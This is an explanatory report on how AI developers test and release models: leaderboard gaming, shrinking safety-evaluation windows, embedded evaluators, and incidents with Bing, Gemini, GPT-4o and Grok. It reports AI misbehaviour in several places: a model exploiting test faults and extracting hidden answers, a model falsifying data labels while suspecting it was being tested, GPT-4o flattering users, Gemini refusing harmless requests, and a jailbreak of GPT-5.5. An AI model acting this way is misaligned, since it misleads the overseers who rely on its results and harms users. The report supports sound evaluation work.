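Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site. They entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the operator that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

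The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, which was about 21 points either way for each score. That margin corresponds to a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard errors above the mean. A developer that entered 27 identical models and published only the best score would therefore gain an average of about 22 points from luck alone, which could move it up several places in a crowded part of the ranking. With two identical models, the average gain would be about 6 points.

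Real variants differ in quality, so the total gain can be larger, but part of it then comes from a better model. The size of the total gain is unclear, because Singh and colleagues, describing their simulation, put it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. If voting on the released model continues, new votes will gradually remove the part of the gain that was luck.

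The researchers found a subtler advantage in private testing, because developers can keep the real questions that users send to each variant. When the researchers ran three variants instead of one, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automated test whose results closely track the Arena's, but brought little benefit on other tasks. A developer could therefore use private testing to improve a model mainly on the Arena.

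LMArena rejected the criticism, saying that it had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024, that it invited every developer to submit more models, and that a developer who submits fewer is not being treated unfairly. It also said it made no sense to show scores for models that the public could not use. Co-founder Ion Stoica told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, and they disclosed this.

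LMArena's reply doesn't address the statistical point. Readers who know that private testing exists still can't tell whether a score is the only one or the best of 27. Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a stated number of private variants at a time, such as three. They accepted that private testing has good uses, and publishing the number of variants would preserve most of them. The ranked model should also be the released one. Meta's high-ranking entry for Llama 4 Maverick was a version tuned for conversation, different from the one people could download.

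### How long safety evaluators get

Companies in a preview want to know whether the model is useful to them, while outside safety evaluators check whether it can do something dangerous or would act against its users or developer. The evaluators need time because they often have to design a new test when an old one gives a strange result.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time testers had to evaluate its models. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* quotes its report that testers had "just a few days" for evaluations that had once taken weeks or months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, the newspaper reported, while some had less than a week for o3, released in 2025. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

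OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which it submitted to an international reporting scheme the same month, gives the example of GPT-4o. More than 100 outside red teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, tested that model over several months. That example dates from 2024, so it does not contradict the report about o3. The argument about automation is stronger, because a computer can repeat thousands of known tests overnight, and a week in 2025 could cover more of them than a week in 2022, although automation helps less with dangers for which nobody has yet written a test.

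Developers other than OpenAI also set short deadlines. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had with several Anthropic models. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* gives the group's own testing time for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Testing time | Source |
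|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | More than 100 red teamers | Several months | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Apollo Research |

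These figures are not strictly comparable, since the evaluators had different staff and different questions. Apollo's experience with Astra shows why the number of days matters. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of Apollo's test runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Because Astra suspected a test so often and Apollo had so little time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Seven months earlier, Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

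Evaluators can also run out of time to check a repair. After six hours of expert work, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that UK AISI had not been able to verify the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the released version was fixed.

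### Depth of access and the right to publish

Evaluators often have less time than preview companies but see more of the model. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version through an API. It also received a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual guardrails, the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), and answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's internal practices, none of which an ordinary business customer gets.

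METR examined how Sol had solved its tasks. Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. This cheating affected METR's estimate of Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours. METR considered neither estimate reliable.

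A company that ran Sol on an internal benchmark and looked only at the final scores would have counted tasks the model cheated on as successes. It might then have sincerely praised the model for results that METR would have marked as failures.

METR published all this under an NDA, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report. Both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR stated that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. It also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI approved a report with unflattering findings, but it might act differently if a finding threatened a launch.

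Evaluators have more freedom with models whose weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developers, but says an evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen had "no company involvement". Evaluators' freedom also depends on their agreement with the developer. In a separate exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies allowed more access to nonpublic information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

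### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

Longer tests of finished models would still miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic promised such a program, and then, on September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

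Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's principles for outside assessors included time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication. This is normal for security flaws, where early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a model misleads its users, who could protect themselves if they knew.

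The program OpenAI announced on November 16 had rules on the scope of access, a secure on-site workplace, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The terms differed between the four groups it selected. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that would spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's control. METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he considered it useful.

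Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought and review some of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request the removal of nonpublic information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

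The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits, because the program is meant to examine the risks of OpenAI's staff using those models. If Transluce found a fault in a model that OpenAI never released, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

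Critics thought the program fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI responded that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

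By December 4, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If so, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models would act against their users or whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it. Apollo could complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work. A company that signs an ordinary preview NDA has no such right and may not be free to mention that it tried the model.

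## Behavior problems found after release, 2023–2025

Between 2023 and 2025, members of the public, who sign no NDA, posted screenshots of misbehaving chatbots from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each company then published an explanation. The explanations leave out a lot, but together with press reports they show how the problems got past the companies' tests and whether a slower release would have helped.

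### Bing Chat's hostile conversations

Microsoft opened its GPT-4-based Bing chatbot to people on a waiting list on February 7, 2023, and planned to admit millions within weeks. The Jakarta Post (2023) reported that by February 15, Reddit users were describing how the chatbot scolded them and denied obvious facts. The next morning, *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and told him he was not happily married.

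According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft and OpenAI staff began trying to provoke harmful replies from GPT-4 in late summer 2022. Specialists later attacked Bing itself in several rounds, while other testers looked for shortcomings without trying to break it. Microsoft also built a simulation in which one program played the user, following templates written by experts, and GPT-4 checked the resulting conversations for harmful content. Microsoft did not say how much of the simulation existed at launch.

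The problems occurred mostly in chats of 15 or more questions. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* gives two causes: long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and the model tended to copy the user's tone. Both follow from how Bing worked, because with each new question it sent the model the recent conversation along with its standing instructions and search results. A long argument therefore made up a growing part of the model's input. Microsoft had expected people to look things up and had not fully foreseen that they would chat for entertainment, which a few did for two hours. The overall ratings gave little sign of a problem, since 71% of users who rated the AI-powered answers gave them a thumbs-up.

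By February 21, Microsoft had limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. The chatbot forgot each conversation when it ended. Microsoft kept the model in place but removed the conditions in which it misbehaved. The limit made little difference to most users. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reported that the vast majority found their answers within five questions and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

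Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to accept, because if 1% of conversations are that long, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Testers can also hold long conversations on purpose once they think to try it.

Microsoft also had a warning from a user in India, where it had been testing a chatbot codenamed Sydney, based on earlier models, since late 2020. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes the complaint, which the user posted on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022. The user quoted insults from Sydney much like those Roose and others later received, though *Fortune* could not confirm that the quotations were authentic. According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023), the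 Microsoft representative who replied did not understand the complaint. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, first said that a year of testing had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type" and later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Bloomberg (2023), however, reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting the chatbot to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. If so, some of its engineers knew about the behavior, and the company launched the chatbot without having solved the problem.

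Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the board it had set up with OpenAI to review the safety of AI systems before release, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarized in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). OpenAI had advised against the tests. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 but later confirmed it.

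### Gemini's inaccurate historical images

At the start of February 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating images of people, using the Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, users pointed out that Gemini had given people implausible ethnicities in some historical images. The images spread widely, and on February 22 Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. This suited requests such as "someone walking a dog", which don't specify the person, but Google had not made exceptions for requests that specified a kind of person or a historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious "over time" than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether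 the model became more cautious before or after the launch. If it was after, no test before release could have caught the problem.

Google had tried to prevent violent and sexual images and depictions of real people, but Raghavan did not mention testing historical requests. Testers could probably have found the problem in an afternoon by asking for scenes from different centuries. Google promised to do "extensive testing" before restoring the feature.

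### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

Much more is known about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI published two explanations within days, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. After the update, it praised users excessively. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. It also validated users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy.

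OpenAI makes such an update by training an existing model further, first on examples of good replies and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to many prompts, a scoring system rates them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

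OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an invented example of how this can happen, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Training favors the flattering reply once user approval makes up more than a third of the total.

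The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI had tested many of the adjustments separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI believed the combination caused the problem, and that memory made it worse in some cases. The *Times* reported a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

### The tests before the April update

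OpenAI ran several kinds of tests before the update, including offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks that it gives a model before any user sees it. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, though OpenAI also checked the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

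None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work had not become part of the release process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model with goals so clearly different from the ones the company wanted.

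OpenAI then put the most promising candidates through an A/B test, which, like a canary release, compares users of the new version with users of the old one. If the developer assigns users at random, the groups differ only by version and by chance, so an A/B test gives better evidence than a private preview. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

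The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, according to four employees who spoke to the *Times*. A flattering chatbot could do well on both measures. People may return because the chatbot solved their problem or because it praised them, and the number of returning users doesn't show which. By choosing the candidate that users liked best, OpenAI may have selected for flattery a second time, after rewarding it in training.

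The test was probably large enough to detect more serious effects if OpenAI had searched the conversations for signs of distress. At the time, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. After releasing GPT-5 in August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, two groups of 100,000 users would each contain about 70 such people. If a new version doubled the number in its group to 140, the difference of 70 would be a clear result, at nearly five times its standard error of √(70 + 140), or about 14.5.

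### The decision to ship

Specialists at OpenAI also talked to the model before release, in what the company calls a "vibe check", and thought something was off. Accounts differ on how clearly they identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that before the release, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

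OpenAI trusted the favorable A/B test results over the judgment of its specialist testers, and later called this "the wrong call". It had some reason to do so, since a company that lets a few employees' impressions overrule thousands of users may reject good updates because its staff dislike change. However, the A/B test measured what users liked, while the specialists were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

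OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. By Sunday the company had judged the update a failure. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, which it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

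The rollback did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG internally. Sam Altman had implicitly criticized GG as well when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding, which older versions lacked. Altman and other executives had also been warned in March by emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

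The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it should not be blamed for all of these cases. They suggest that the problem existed before the update that drew attention to it and continued afterward. An A/B test against the previous version could miss such a problem, because if both versions flatter people, the test shows only which one does it more.

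### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model away from sycophancy and let more users test updates before release. The second explanation was more specific about the release process:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and nobody could measure the problem precisely.
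- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process, and OpenAI would improve its other offline evaluations and its A/B tests.
- Specialists' hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, who would give OpenAI direct feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI did not say who could block a launch or how strong an objection had to be, and the public may never learn about a blocked launch. The alpha phase would help because volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down. But the volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and may miss what happens to a lonely person who talks to the model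 for hours.

The commercial pressure behind the decision also remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by year-end.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users in public on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, a code update accidentally restored old instructions that told Grok how to interpret users' posts. Over the next day, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies, in some cases without any prompting, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled it 16 hours after the update.

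Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and looked for the cause with ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. They identified three instructions: to be blunt and not fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post being answered, and to be engaging and reply like a human. In a thread that already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to produce more of it. Bing had also copied its users' tone, but xAI had instructed Grok to do so.

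xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions. It did not mention any tests of the update before release. Musk then gave a different explanation. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative (2025) reported. Both explanations may be partly right, since instructions can bring out tendencies that a model picked up in training. But if Musk was right, deleting three lines removed only the trigger.

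### Would a slower rollout have helped?

| Case | What changed | Tests the developer described | Who noticed | Time from release to correction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | New chatbot on an early GPT-4 | Red teaming, stress tests, trials in India | A user in India before launch; preview users within 8 days | At most 2 weeks | Shorter conversations |
| Gemini images, 2024 | New image feature tuned for variety | None specified | Users, after about 3 weeks | About 3 weeks | No images of people |
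| GPT-4o, 2025 | New reward signal, memory and data | Offline evaluations, expert checks, A/B test | Expert testers before release; users at once | 3 days to a new system prompt, 5 to full rollback | Previous version restored |
| Grok, 2025 | Old instructions restored by accident | None | xAI staff, the next morning | 16 hours | Chatbot disabled, code removed |

A slower rollout would probably have helped most with Grok. A canary release to 5% of traffic would have cut hateful posts to about a twentieth. Software can also recognize praise of Hitler much more reliably than flattery, so an automatic comparison of the two versions might have stopped the update that night, while the staff were asleep.

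The benefit of a limited release is less certain for Gemini. It would have meant fewer bad images, but the fault was public for about three weeks before it caused an outcry, and with fewer users it might have taken longer to be noticed. Google could have found the fault without outside users by testing historical requests itself.

Nobody appears to have measured the faults in Gemini and Grok before release. In the other two cases, people noticed the problem before the wide release, but the company overlooked or overruled them. Microsoft rolled Bing out slowly, running trials for more than two years and then admitting people from a waiting list. Much of that time was of limited use, because the trials began with older models and the complaint that resembled the later failures reached a support representative who didn't know what it was about. The waiting list did help, because it gave Microsoft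 time to limit the length of conversations before opening Bing to everyone.

OpenAI's A/B test was a small first stage. Testing a hundred times as many users would have made the margin of error ten times smaller and OpenAI even more confident that people liked HH. A longer test might have shown users growing tired of the flattery, but it might equally have shown them returning more and more often. In an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, so heavy use was not good evidence that the chatbot was helping them.

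A delay could have helped OpenAI if the Model Behavior team had used the time to test its impression, for example by giving both versions the same bad business plans and counting how often each one praised them. Without such a test, a longer rollout would have affected fewer people, about 25 million a week if 5% of users had received the update, but it would not have strengthened the team's objection.

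### Preparing to restrict or withdraw a model

All four companies had to decide what to do after the problem had become public. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argues that developers should make most of these decisions in advance. The paper is about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. It assumes that tests before release will miss some dangers and that others will arise later, when users connect a model to new tools or find ways to make it more capable.

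A deployment correction is any restriction a developer places on a released model. The paper describes five kinds: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. Microsoft's daily limit restricted how often people could use its model. Microsoft's resetting of conversations and Google's decision to stop generating images of people both removed capabilities or features. xAI temporarily shut Grok down.

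The paper proposes a four-step procedure borrowed from cybersecurity. First, the developer lists the dangers it expects, sets a threshold for acting on each, and decides who has the authority to act. It also agrees with important customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Second, it monitors the model and investigates alarms. Third, if an alarm is real, it contains the damage, fixes the cause and informs customers and, where appropriate, the authorities. Fourth, it decides whether to restore the model and examines why its tests missed the problem. The paper also suggests sharing the authority to stop a model, as Toyota did when it let any worker on the production line stop the line by pulling a cord.

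In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an automatic rule suspends a model for most customers when users mark more than 3% of its replies as unsatisfactory. The head of the security team then shuts the model down completely before dawn, without waking the chief executive. The real cases show how hard it is to choose such a rule. Bing would have triggered this one immediately because 29% of its ratings were not thumbs-up, though many of those had nothing to do with hostility. Users in the A/B test liked GPT-4o's flattery, so the same rule might never have suspended that model. OpenAI would have needed a rule based on a direct measure of sycophancy, which it lacked.

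O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions if it cannot tell whether they share the fault. OpenAI faced this problem with GG and chose to keep the newer capabilities.

The paper describes several drawbacks of its proposal. Withdrawing a model can break the products that other companies have built on it and drive those customers to competitors. In some industries, an interruption could cause serious economic harm or even deaths. The developer may also face legal claims if its contracts do not reserve the right to restrict the model. These problems grow as more people depend on a model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before many customers relied on either. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in 2025, some people who were emotionally attached to ChatGPT said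 they felt they had lost a friend.

False alarms are another drawback. If the thresholds are too sensitive, the developer will interrupt a healthy service, or its staff will start to ignore the warnings. The method also can't do much about models with public weights.

The paper also warns that a cautious company that withdraws its model may lose business to a competitor that keeps a similar model running. A company that is confident it can withdraw a model later may test it less thoroughly before release, so the paper insists that prevention comes first. To make withdrawal less costly, it suggests clearer contracts, credits for affected customers, and common rules for the industry. Developers could also pool their losses from withdrawals, as shipowners pool theirs in mutual insurance clubs.

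## Launch-day outages and limited computing capacity, 2023–2026

Developers often have no spare chips on launch days, so users may find that a model that passed its tests is slow or unreachable, or that they get a different model from the one they requested. The shortage also makes it harder to replace a faulty model.

### Why a new model strains a service

Language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which are expensive and scarce. A frontier model is too large for a single chip. Anthropic splits each of its models across tens of chips or more, according to its report *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A larger model occupies more hardware for each request, and a model that reasons at length before answering occupies it for longer.

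Demand also jumps, because regular users try the new model at once and the publicity attracts new ones. The developer usually has to keep the old model running too, because other companies have built products on it and the developer may need to roll back to it. Chips loaded with one model can't serve requests for the other until the operator reloads them.

Suppose a service uses 70% of its computing capacity. A new model needs 1.5 times as much computing per request as the old one, and half of all requests move to it on the first day. The load rises to 87.5% of capacity. If launch publicity also brings 15% more requests, the load passes 100%.

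### How delays grow with load

Service gets worse well before that point. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple estimate for a single server that handles requests one at a time, when both the arrivals and the time each request takes vary at random:

time in system = service time / (1 − utilization)

Utilization, u, is the share of time that the server is busy, and the time in the system includes waiting. The formula combines two standard results. The average number of requests in the system is u/(1 − u), and by Little's law it also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time in the system. Dividing u/(1 − u) by the arrival rate therefore gives the average time in the system. Because u divided by the arrival rate is the service time, the result is the service time divided by 1 − u.

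At 50% load, a request takes twice its service time, at 80% five times, and at 95% 20 times. A reply that needs two seconds on an idle server takes 10 seconds at 80% load and 40 seconds at 95%. A 19% rise in demand is enough to move a server from 80% to 95% load. If demand rises by 25% from the 80% level, requests arrive as fast as the server can handle them, and the line grows without limit.

Real services have many servers, and any free server can take the next request. With 100 servers sharing one line, a request at 95% load takes on average only about 1.1 times the service time. A large service can therefore run much closer to full than the formula suggests, but its operators get less warning. The service still seems fine at 95% load, when 6% more demand would exceed its capacity.

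Language model servers also work on many requests at once, and each request slows down a little as others join. Service times vary more than the formula assumes, since one user wants a one-line answer and another wants an hour of programming. If the standard deviation of the service time is three times the mean instead of equal to it, the average wait on a single server is five times as long.

Failures can also add to the load. When a faulty deployment cut ChatGPT's successful conversation requests by about 35%, OpenAI saw retries temporarily increase traffic. If 35% of attempts fail and apps retry every failed request until it succeeds, the number of attempts rises by 54%. To prevent this, operators often reject excess requests immediately, so users of an overloaded chatbot may get an error message instead of a long wait.

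A configuration change can overload a service even when the number of users doesn't rise. OpenAI (2026) reported that a change on July 14, 2026, sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity. Some users could not load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes, until the company reversed the change.

### Ways to reduce demand

New data centers take months or years to build, so a developer that runs short on launch day has to limit demand instead.

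| Measure | Who goes without | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | New users, until their turn comes | Some go to a competitor |
| Rate limit | The heaviest users | It can interrupt a long task |
| Paused sign-ups | People who want to subscribe | The developer turns away revenue |
| Smaller substitute model | Users over their limit, or everyone at busy times | Answers get worse, perhaps without users knowing why |
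| Delayed access | Usually people who don't pay | Early feedback comes only from paying customers |

Rate limits can be effective because use is uneven. If 5% of users send 40% of the requests, a cap that halves their use cuts the total by a fifth. That would reduce a service's load from 95% to 76%, and the delay in a simple queueing formula would fall from 20 times the service time to about four. Anthropic relied on the same unevenness when it introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025, which it estimated would apply to fewer than 5% of them.

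Users can see most of these measures, but they can't tell when a developer substitutes a smaller model unless the developer labels it. Whenever a chatbot seems to get worse, some users suspect that the company quietly swaps models at busy times.

### OpenAI's paused subscriptions and image limits

OpenAI announced custom versions of ChatGPT and a cheaper GPT-4 model, GPT-4 Turbo, at its developer conference on November 6, 2023. Two days later ChatGPT had a major outage, and OpenAI reported abnormal traffic that looked like a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a service with requests. On November 14, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was pausing new subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus because the surge in use since the conference had exceeded its capacity. OpenAI reopened subscriptions on December 13, and Altman said the company had found more GPUs.

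OpenAI's pause on new $20-a-month subscriptions is one of the clearest cases of a developer restricting access and citing limited capacity as the reason. The company had no commercial incentive to turn away paying customers it could serve. The pause protected existing subscribers and lasted as long as the chip shortage did.

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, planning to offer it to free users as well as subscribers. People used it to turn family photographs into cartoons, which they shared widely on social media. A day later, chief executive Sam Altman announced a delay for free users. On March 27 he wrote that "our GPUs are melting" and that OpenAI would temporarily limit how many images people could make. He promised free users three a day. They had access by the end of the month, when Altman reported that ChatGPT had gained a million users in one hour. OpenAI's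 chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said people had made more than 700 million images in little over a week, or roughly 1,000 a second.

No preview could have measured this demand, because it came from people copying each other. OpenAI could have admitted users in smaller groups from the start, but it would then have had to guess how popular the feature would be, and Altman said its expectations had already been high. The surge also affected other products. On April 1, Altman warned users to expect delayed releases, breakages and occasional slow service.

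### GPT-5's broken switcher and the return of GPT-4o

GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, had a built-in way to save computing capacity. In ChatGPT, an automatic switcher sent most questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. Once users reached their limit, smaller versions of the models handled further questions.

GPT-5 disappointed many users on its first day. On August 8, Altman said that the switcher had been out of service for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was. ChatGPT was still answering, so ordinary uptime monitoring would have shown little wrong. OpenAI could have tracked the share of questions that reached the reasoning model, which should change abruptly if a switcher fails. Altman did not say how many replies the fault affected, so it's hard to tell how much of the first day's criticism applied to GPT-5 itself.

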